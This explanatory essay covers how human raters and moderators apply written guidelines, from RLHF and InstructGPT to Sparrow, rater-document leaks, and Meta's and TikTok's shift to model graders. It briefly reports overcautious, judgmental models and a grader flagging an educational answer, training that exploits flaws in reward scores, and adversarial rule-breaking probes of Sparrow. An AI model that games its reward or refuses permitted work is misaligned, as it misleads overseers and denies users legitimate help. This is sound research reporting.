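Until February 2022, Sama had workers in Nairobi, besides its moderators, who labelled text under the rules of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. According to TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), OpenAI copied a method that social media companies such as Facebook already used. It had people label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, then used the examples to train software that detects similar text.

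Some of the same problems arose here too. Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted the most extreme images and blamed a miscommunication, as PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* reports. Public accounts don't show whether OpenAI's request was unclear or Sama misread it. OpenAI also said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support, according to MobileSyrup. Facebook had responded similarly to questions about its own vendors. Sama ended the contract eight months early, and in January 2023 it announced that it would stop all work on sensitive content, including its moderation for Facebook, BigDATAwire reports.

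Some people both moderate content and label data. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems for harmful behaviour, and 24 of them did both. The researchers found participants through company contacts and referrals, so the share among all such workers could be quite different.

### From a guideline to a model's behaviour

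A detector needs only simple labels, such as "violent" or "not violent". Developers commonly shape a chatbot's answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. AI systems now make many of these comparisons.

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to admit doubt where the facts are doubtful. Its staff write a guideline, "prefer answers that show appropriate humility", and send it to a vendor, which hires and trains raters. A rater reads a question with two or more answers and picks the best. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much raters would like them. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also penalizes moving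 too far from the starting model, to limit how much the training exploits flaws in the scores.

In this process the chatbot never reads the guideline. It gets only the raters' interpretation of it, as the reward model has summarised it.

| Step | Content moderation | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Policy team | The developer's researchers and policy staff |
| Turning it into instructions | Internal guidelines | Rater guidelines, some of them written by vendors |
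| Supplying workers | Accenture, Genpact, Sama | Scale AI, Surge AI, GlobalLogic |
| Deciding | A moderator removes a post or leaves it up | A rater picks the better answer |
| Effect of one decision | One post comes down or stays up | The reward model gets one more example |
| Checking | Auditors re-decide a sample | Developers compare raters with one another and test the trained model |
| Objecting | The user can appeal | Users never see the rater's choice |

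### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed early account of these steps. It describes how researchers at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, choosing people whose judgements matched the researchers' own on a screening test. The researchers kept the team small so that they could talk to it easily, and they answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, whereas moderators in Phoenix had no comparable arrangement.

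Even so, the trained raters agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Another group, whom OpenAI hired through the same vendors without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers had agreed with one another on about 73%. Although the task was different, this suggests that contractors' misunderstandings were not the main reason for the disagreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, found only 63% agreement among its raters, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random.

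OpenAI changed its instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. Its researchers first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but found that this required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Facebook had moved from standards towards bright-line rules for similar reasons.

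OpenAI made a larger change to the priorities it gave raters. When they produced the training data, it told them to value helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". They had put off deciding when the model should refuse a request. A rater who followed the training guidelines perfectly was teaching the model priorities that its developers did not ultimately hold. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when a user asked it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than the older GPT-3 model of the same size.

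The guidelines also included an instruction for raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction had led raters to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. They didn't test this, so it's unclear whether the raters took the instruction too far or the reward model generalised from their sensible choices to questions where hedging made no sense.

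A good instruction to raters can also fail to change the model's behavior. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation told raters that a truthful answer to a question like why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise. InstructGPT nevertheless offered several theories about why people need to eat socks after meditating. The researchers thought that too few of the training questions contained a false premise. Raters can pass a rule on to a model only through the examples they see, whereas a moderator can remember a rule for years before seeing a post it covers.

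### Sparrow

Later in 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI company, tried asking raters about one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They wrote each rule so that a rater could understand it without reading the others. For example, the rule against financial advice included its own exception for general questions about investment.

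Sparrow's raters did two jobs. In one, they chose the best of several replies, as InstructGPT's raters had. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. DeepMind trained a separate reward model on these judgments to predict whether a reply broke a given rule.

Asking raters about specific rules tells the developer which rule is causing trouble, whereas a preference between two answers mixes together every reason a rater might have. The method resembles what Facebook did when it reduced each subject to yes-or-no questions. It also has the same weakness, because raters probing a listed rule won't necessarily report a harm that no rule covers. Glaese and colleagues didn't claim the list was complete, and thought it needed a lot of expansion before real use.

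Raters had to finish an interactive tutorial and pass comprehension checks, but they still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The researchers attributed this partly to missing knowledge and partly to requirements that were "ambiguous or under-specified". Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. Each rater judged their own attempts, so the 8% depends on how each rater understood the rule.

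### Google's raters

By 2023 this work was an industry that shared some vendors with moderation. Raters for Google's chatbot Bard worked for Appen and for Accenture, Facebook's largest moderation vendor, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Documents seen by Bloomberg and quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. Raters said they had to check answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in either.

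Three minutes is much longer than the 50 seconds Sama's Facebook moderators had, but a rater has more to read. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that reading a text takes at least 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character. Two answers of 1,500 characters each would take at least 75 seconds to read, leaving the Bard rater at most 105 seconds to look up the dose and decide.

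The same study recruited 400 people online, nine in ten of them from Africa, to compare pairs of research summaries much as raters do. It excluded ratings made in less than 40% of the minimum reading time, along with other poor-quality data. The exclusion rate was 46.8%, which the study describes as normal for such research. A vendor that supervises its raters may do better, but a developer that doesn't check reading times could be training a model partly on guesses.

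Much of Google's rating later went through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that about 90 other contractors recruited raters, and that many of them competed for contracts from GlobalLogic. Guidelines from Google to raters, and questions from raters to Google, could therefore pass through two companies.

In December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters for Gemini, Bard's successor, learned that they could no longer skip questions because they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new guideline: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could skip only when a lot of information was missing or when the content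 was harmful and needed special consent. One rater objected that skipping had improved accuracy by passing the question to someone better qualified. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters were generally told to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format. That is true, and a rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is badly laid out. But she may give a high mark to a clear answer with the wrong dose. Her note helps only if somebody at Google excludes her mark from the medical accuracy figures.

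Google also said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that it combines them to measure how well its systems work. If so, a rater's mistake wouldn't train Gemini to give the wrong dose, but it could still make a bad version of Gemini look good enough to release.

GlobalLogic also employs more specialised "super-raters". One of them, a task lead named Levario, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces", which he criticised in February 2025. Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025) reports on the resulting legal complaint. The dispute was over pay, but raters who are nervous about talking to one another are also less likely to discover that they read a guideline differently.

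Developers have responded to the shortage of expertise partly by hiring experts. Scale AI brought in contractors with doctorates and nursing qualifications, and OpenAI turned increasingly to Mercor, a company that finds such people, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Generalists are still in demand. The vendor Turing, for example, has advertised for them to evaluate how Gemini uses information from a person's connected Google apps.

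Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes how experts at Surge AI, another vendor, also write the scorecards used to judge a model's work. Surge's clients therefore pay it both to write part of the rules and to apply them.

### What the leaks revealed

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept training materials for projects with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI in public Google Docs. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that outsiders could edit some of them. There is no report that anyone tampered with an instruction. But if someone had, every rater who opened the document would have seen the altered instruction and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

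Surge AI hires raters for models including Claude through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, Futurism reports. Two Surge documents leaked the same summer. Inc. magazine obtained one of them, a set of safety guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although somebody had updated it in July 2024. If it was only for research, it may never have influenced a client's model.

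The other document, a spreadsheet, listed websites that workers fine-tuning Claude should use or avoid. Approved sources included Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were banned. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider asked about it. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reports that Anthropic said Surge had made the list "without our involvement" and that it had not known of it until that day. Surge declined to comment on this point.

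If Anthropic's account is right, the spreadsheet is the closest known counterpart to the local rules in Cognizant's Phoenix office, because a vendor filled a gap in its instructions without the client knowing. The Phoenix rules affected only the posts that one office reviewed, whereas a rule that a vendor's raters follow can affect a model's answers to everyone who uses it. No one has shown that the spreadsheet changed Claude's answers.

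### How training amplifies a majority

Suppose 70% of raters take the ambiguous guideline about "appropriate humility" to mean that the more hesitant answer is always better. A user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. One answer is a plain yes, with an explanation of air pressure. The other is that opinions differ and many factors matter. The guideline's writers want the plain answer, but 70% of raters choose the hesitant one.

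A standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores, *d*, into the probability that a rater prefers the hesitant answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Training adjusts the scores until this probability matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula gives 0.7 when

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The hesitant answer therefore scores about 0.85 higher. At this point the reward model accurately reflects the raters' division, and anyone could recover the 70–30 split from the scores.

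The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give an answer than the starting model was. InstructGPT's training used a penalty of this form, sometimes with an extra term to preserve general language skills. Without the extra term, the chatbot that does best gives each answer a probability proportional to

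starting probability × e^(score / β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the hesitant answer over the plain one by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, that is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either answer before training will give the hesitant one 99.98% of the time afterward. One that gave the hesitant answer only 1% of the time before training will give it 98% of the time afterward.

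| Raters who prefer the hesitant answer | Difference in score | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) | Chatbot gives the hesitant answer, starting from 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.98% |

The amplification comes from the low penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the odds would rise only 2.3 times, and a chatbot that started evenly balanced would reproduce the raters' 70–30 split. The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical best result. Developers often stop earlier, so in practice the effect would usually be weaker, though in the same direction.

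If moderators were divided the same way, with 70% misreading a rule, and each of 1,000 affected posts went to one moderator at random, about 700 users would get the wrong decision and 300 the right one. Two moderators reviewing the same post would disagree 42% of the time. Users would notice that similar posts get different treatment, and a blind double review would quickly expose the problem. The chatbot, by contrast, gives practically all of 1,000 users the same wrong answer, and people could easily mistake its consistency for a clear rule applied well.

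But pooling helps in the top row of the table, where only 30% of raters misread the guideline. Training almost eliminates their mistake, whereas if 30% of moderators misread the rule, 300 of every 1,000 posts would still be judged wrongly. Pooling raters' choices works better than moderation when most raters understand the rule and worse when most don't.

The developer might not be able to tell which case it is in from the usual figures. If raters split 70–30 on the affected comparisons, two raters chosen at random will agree 58% of the time. If these comparisons are 5% of the total and raters agree on 72.6% of the rest, overall agreement falls only to 71.9%, a smaller change than the margin of error OpenAI reported. A reward model that often fails to predict raters' choices wouldn't look unusual either. InstructGPT's reward model was correct 72.4% of the time for raters whose choices it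 had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other raters.

If several people rated the same comparison, the developer could look for questions on which they disagreed. To save money, OpenAI had just one person label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Each person ranked four to nine answers to a question, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so a single misreading could affect many examples.

Correcting the guideline doesn't change the choices raters have already made. Suppose they made 24,000 comparisons under the old wording, all favouring hesitant answers, and 6,000 under the new wording, all favouring plain ones. If the developer trains on the whole set, 80% of the examples still follow the old rule, and with β = 0.1 the odds of a hesitant answer increase by a factor of about a million. A moderator who hears of a new rule can stop applying the old one, but a developer has to find the old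 labels and remove them or pay raters to redo them.

### Testing the trained model

Developers have an advantage over platforms because they can test the finished product before anybody uses it. A developer can put 200 questions to a new model in minutes, change the training data and ask them again, whereas Facebook could not ask all 15,000 of its reviewers to decide the same 200 posts every time it changed a rule.

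The result still depends on who judges the answers. In the boiling-water example, the trained chatbot is always hesitant. If testers come from the same pool as the raters, only 30% will mark its answers as wrong. If the developer asks three testers and goes by the majority, it will record an error about 22% of the time. And if it asks testers which model they prefer, 70% will choose the new chatbot's answers over the old one's plain ones, so the misreading will look like an improvement.

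InstructGPT's main measure was a preference rate of this kind. OpenAI checked it with raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred the new model about as often as the original ones did. That is good evidence that the model had not merely adapted to the tastes of 40 particular people, but weaker evidence against a misreading of the instructions that both groups shared, because the new raters came from the same vendors and presumably read similar instructions.

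As in moderation, the people who wrote the rule can catch a shared misreading by judging a sample of answers themselves. They would mark every hesitant answer about boiling water as wrong.

Clear instructions can also make evaluators much more consistent, at least when the answers are easy to judge. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measured how well AI agents completed paid freelance projects. Evaluators compared each AI's work with a human professional's and had up to 20 minutes per project, or 30 minutes when comparing two AIs. With the final version of the instructions, they agreed 94.4% of the time. However, the AIs' work often contained glaring errors, and the researchers expected evaluation to take longer as the work improved. Agreement may also fall, since evaluators will have to compare pieces of work that are both fairly good.

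Tests cover only the questions that developers think of. Moderation has a partial safeguard against this problem that AI training lacks, because a user whose post is removed can appeal the decision. That is how the lost guidance on Öcalan came to light. A chatbot's user can complain about a bad answer, but can't see the choices that produced it or ask anyone to reconsider them. However, a consistent fault affects so many people that their complaints may form an obvious pattern.

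### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

The boiling-water example has a right answer, but on many questions about offensive jokes, politics or religion, the 30% may fully understand the guideline and hold different values from the 70%.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree about whether an AI's answer is safe. Some raters misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the answer. Some face an ambiguous rule, such as a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether it applies to quoting such language for teaching. Others have different ideas of what is harmful. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a majority vote treats all three alike. A developer can train the raters who misunderstood and rewrite the ambiguous rule, but when values differ,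 it has to decide openly whose to follow.

Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't say accurately why they made a choice, so the researchers inferred each rater's working rule from the labels instead. They listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition", and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text, about ten on average. For each rater, they fitted a simple model of which concepts, alone or together, led to a verdict of "unsafe". These models could reveal that two raters who had read the same guideline were applying different rules.

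These simple models predicted the labels of AI judges with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers also applied them to human ratings and found that priorities differed systematically between demographic groups and that raters had sometimes read the instructions differently. A platform could try the same method on its moderators' decisions to look for local rules like those in Phoenix. The method would probably miss some, because a list of the concepts in a post may not distinguish a sarcastic caption from a sincere one.

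Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because a writer who clarifies a rule often has to take a side. Facebook's writers took a side whenever they added a group to the list of protected characteristics or left one off.

The arithmetic of training makes this choice more important. Suppose 70% of raters find a joke harmless and the 30% who belong to the group it mocks find it insulting. With the same penalty weight, a chatbot that started out equally likely to tell the joke or a harmless alternative would tell the joke almost every time after training. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. If the developer counts each of those raters three times, they outweigh the majority 90 to 70, and the chatbot tells the joke only about 7%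 of the time. Training amplifies whichever side is ahead, so neither weighting produces much of a compromise.

They also suggested training models that can follow the preferences of different groups, which resembles TikTok's use of different rules for Tunisia and the Gulf. The developer would still have to decide which groups get their own version and who speaks for each group.

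## Replacing moderators and raters with models

Platforms have long used software to find violations. Older classifiers learn from thousands of posts that people have labelled, so after a rule change somebody has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A model grader, an AI system that judges content in place of a person, can work directly from the written rule. For each post, software assembles a prompt containing the policy, the post and a list of possible labels. The model picks a label, sometimes giving a reason, and the software removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to a person.

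When a model applies the policy, the policy team can change every later decision by editing the text the model is given. The exception for Burt Reynolds's photograph, which took four days to reach Facebook's moderators, could have taken effect within minutes. A model also doesn't get tired, leave after a year or hurry to protect its average handling time, and it receives the rule directly rather than through a team leader.

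Some of the old causes of the gap could return with models. Longer prompts cost more to process, which gives a platform a reason to trim exceptions from its policy. They also slow a model down, but only modestly in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the September 2026 study of Bluesky's rules. One model handled 61 posts a minute with short definitions of each label and 49 with the full policy. Even the slower rate is 1.2 seconds a post, compared with the 50 seconds that Sama's moderators had in Nairobi.

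A prompt can also leave out a rule, and a model that depends on the prompt then cannot apply it. When Facebook lost its guidance on Abdullah Öcalan in 2018, a moderator who remembered the guidance could still have applied it.

### The cuts at Meta and TikTok

In May 2025 Meta reported that large language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta was also using them to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced systems would take over much of the work in the next few years, once they consistently did better than its existing methods. Meta also said it would rely less on vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as ruling on appeals against disabled accounts.

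In early tests, Meta said, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught. Some of these gains came from using information that moderators don't see. One system prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. The extra information is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the system would interpret a sarcastic caption correctly.

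The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The 90% target applied only to certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) omits that limit. The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited better results.

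Workers at vendors, including Covalen in Dublin, were among the first to lose their jobs. TikTok has also cut its own staff. *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*, a letter organised by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, describes more than 400 proposed cuts in London. Israel reports that 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany had already lost their jobs.

Not all of this work went to models. Most of the 667 Dublin jobs that TikTok put at risk in July 2026 were in trust and safety, and others were in AI data annotation. The Irish Times (2026) reports that TikTok planned 321 new roles in the city, for a net loss of about 300 jobs, and would divide the remaining work among other countries, vendors and automated systems. One employee said TikTok's use of AI had grown markedly but doubted that it was the main reason for the cuts. The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up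 to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that the company was also moving quality assurance to other regional hubs. For some roles, the restructuring may put more distance between moderators and policy writers. By mid-September TikTok was planning further Dublin lay-offs (The Irish Times, *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, 2026).

TikTok already relied heavily on software. According to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

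In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's transition had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that they no longer existed. In the Financial Times report, an insider had made a similar complaint about harmless posts being removed, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

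These witnesses are anonymous, and they have reason to dislike the new systems because their colleagues are losing their jobs. But they are well placed to see the failures, and they describe a specific weakness that Meta could check.

### What Meta's figures measure

Meta responded to the Guardian with test results, saying that its newest systems on average make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

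Both figures are relative to human reviewers, and Meta gave no baseline for them. If reviewers remove 540 posts that break the rules and 60 that don't, a system that improved on them by these percentages would remove 594 violating posts and about 52 non-violating ones. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the 60% reduction in mistakes that Meta reported for sexual solicitation.

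An average can also hide a decline in some languages, as this invented example shows.

| Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Widely used languages | 90 | 72 | −20% |
| Less used languages | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| All languages | 100 | 87 | −13% |

Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be right. Results for each language would help show whether they are, and Meta already publishes such results for its automated decisions in the European Union. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged the company to publish its tests and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

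Meta also did not explain who decided what counted as a mistake. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers shared a misreading of a rule, the models could learn it, and people with the same training who marked a test of the models would count it as correct.

In its integrity report for the first half of 2026, Meta repeated its finding that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This figure also sounds more impressive than it is, because it is a share of the hundreds of billions of items people posted rather than of the items Meta removed. If people posted 200 billion items, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals.

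Meta said in the same report that it would start using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If similar models moderate posts and check the sample used for this estimate, an insult they don't recognise will stay up and be counted as harmless, so moderation will appear to be working even as the insult spreads.

### Two models and Bluesky's rules

The Bluesky study shows in more detail how models interpret a policy. Its researchers collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts they expected to be harmless, from organisations such as news outlets and public bodies. Two researchers judged every post, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements.

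The researchers then gave several models the posts and increasingly detailed versions of the policy. Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators, so they used the rules of Hive, the software that applies some of its labels automatically. With these detailed rules, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their decisions were closer to the human ones.

People judged 2.7% of the random posts to break the rules. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of these violations, compared with 12% for Bluesky's own system. But only 55% of the posts Gemini flagged broke the rules, while Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in that sample. A platform that removed everything Gemini flagged would wrongly remove about 15 of every 1,000 posts.

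The researchers more closely compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, models from Google and Alibaba that anyone can download. The two usually chose the same label. They agreed least on the posts that Bluesky had moderated, scoring 0.78 on AC1, a measure that corrects for chance differently from kappa. At that score, they labeled roughly one post in five differently.

When the models agreed, they also tended to cite the same rules. Their rankings of the rules by number of citations had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.58 when they disagreed. In some disagreements, both models found a violation but labeled it differently. For example, Gemma classed a crude insult to Christ as intolerance, while Qwen classed it as rudeness. In others, Gemma flagged a post under the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited an exception and left it alone.

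Two researchers reviewed the disputed cases and chose which model had decided better, or answered "both" or "neither". Their kappa was only 0.27. The fall from 0.81 in the original labelling overstates the change because the task was different, but the low agreement suggests that many of the disputes had no obvious answer. When Gemma labelled a post sexual and Qwen labelled it pornographic, the researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

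The people judging the posts were not professional moderators, and neither they nor the models saw the surrounding conversation, which often determines whether a reply is rude. Bluesky's policy is also fairly short, at about 3,000 words. Meta's is about 26,000 words, so models applying it would have many more rules and exceptions to weigh against one another.

Disagreements like these matter when a platform changes models. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online. Such a switch could change many borderline decisions overnight without anyone editing the policy, whereas a vendor's moderators usually change how they apply the rules more slowly.

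### From raters to written principles

AI developers began replacing raters several years earlier. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes training a chatbot to be harmless using a short list of written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle from the list. Later, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

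This removed the raters' interpretation of harmlessness, but not interpretation itself. The model's understanding of the principles now decided which answers scored well.

OpenAI described its trouble with human labels in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024). Without precise instructions, raters could make a model too cautious or judgmental. When comparing answers about self-harm, some raters preferred those that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a preference could mean paying people to label the data again.

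OpenAI instead broke the desired behaviour into small statements, such as whether a refusal contained an apology or judgmental language. A model graded answers against each statement, and OpenAI combined the results into a score, using a small amount of human data to set the weights. If the policy changed, researchers could rewrite a statement and have the model regrade the old answers. A developer with 24,000 comparisons made under an outdated guideline would no longer have to find raters to redo them.

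Later that year, *Deliberative Alignment* described how OpenAI trained models on the text of its safety policies and scored their responses with a grader that could also consult the text. The models therefore learned the policy directly as well as through the scores.

Model graders are now common in research on chatbots' behaviour too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, uses one model as its judge and repeats the scoring with models from two other companies. People increasingly write the rules and settle disputed cases instead of labelling every answer.

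### Whether model graders agree

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined how graders apply OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether 5,000 answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. InstructGPT's human raters, who had a different task, agreed on about 73% of their comparisons.

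The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the document rather than oversights. In one case, a chatbot answered a question about the algorithms lenders use to assess loans. OpenAI's o3 marked the answer as a violation because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, even though the answer was meant to be educational. In another, the graders disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the relevant information made an answer untruthful. A stress test presumably contains more hard cases than ordinary use, so graders may agree more often on everyday cases.

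Narrower questions produce much more agreement. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models labeled 140 answers to harmful requests. Their labels for whether the chatbot had complied matched on 94.9% of the answers, but their scores for how harmful each answer was matched exactly on only 63%. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people and a model checked whether an answer contained one named violation, much as Sparrow's raters had checked one rule at a time.

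| Question | Judges compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Did the chatbot comply with a harmful request? | Two models | 94.9% | 0.90 |
| Does the answer contain this named violation? | Six people and a model | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| Does the answer comply with OpenAI's Model Spec? | Three models | 68–77% | 0.42 |

The studies used different answers and models, so the wording of the question can't explain the whole difference. Still, model graders, like people, seem to agree more on bright-line rules.

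*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that longer, more detailed definitions of each content category reduced disagreement between models, in the best case by a factor of 57. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who often relied on intuition instead of the written rule. This fits the Indian moderators' habit of reducing long guidelines to a few dos and don'ts.

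High agreement can also be misleading, as it was for the moderator who scored 90% by leaving everything up. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models often agreed simply because they labelled nearly everything "safe", and that their agreement was much weaker when corrected for chance. They were especially inconsistent about cultural sensitivity, which they interpreted differently between languages as well as between models. Adding more models as judges didn't necessarily help.

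### What the text leaves out

Following a policy faithfully is an advantage only if its wording matches what its writers meant. A model that followed the text exactly would remove the Manila tenant's sarcastic post about her landlord's threat. Human moderators sometimes use intuition to spare users the effects of a badly written rule. Replacing them with models could make decisions follow the text more closely but serve its purpose less well.

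A policy team can reduce this risk by putting the reason for each rule in the prompt. In the Bluesky study, this improved the accuracy of some models, though specific rules and exceptions helped more consistently. Reasons also don't settle cases where two purposes conflict, so somebody still has to choose between them. In the study of detailed definitions, most of the remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied, or where the document didn't say what to assume about a user's intentions.

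Missing local knowledge is harder to fix by editing. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and adapt to regional slang and code words. This could be a great improvement for some countries. During the anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from APC, a network of digital-rights organisations. A model that understood Sinhala moderately well might have caught far more than they could, because it could review posts at any hour and in any quantity.

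But a model that can handle a language may not understand what people mean. Aswad and colleagues warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep pace with a sudden crisis. The risk is greatest where a platform has few local speakers to notice the model's mistakes. If a harmless word becomes an insult during a conflict, a model may go on allowing it until somebody changes its instructions or retrains it. Moderators can miss such a change too, but a few of them may hear the word used as an insult at home.

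### When the mistake is the same everywhere

A moderator who misreads a rule makes mistakes only in her own queue, but a model grader that misapplies the rule can repeat the mistake on every similar post on the platform. People who want to break the rules can exploit the mistake as soon as one of them finds it.

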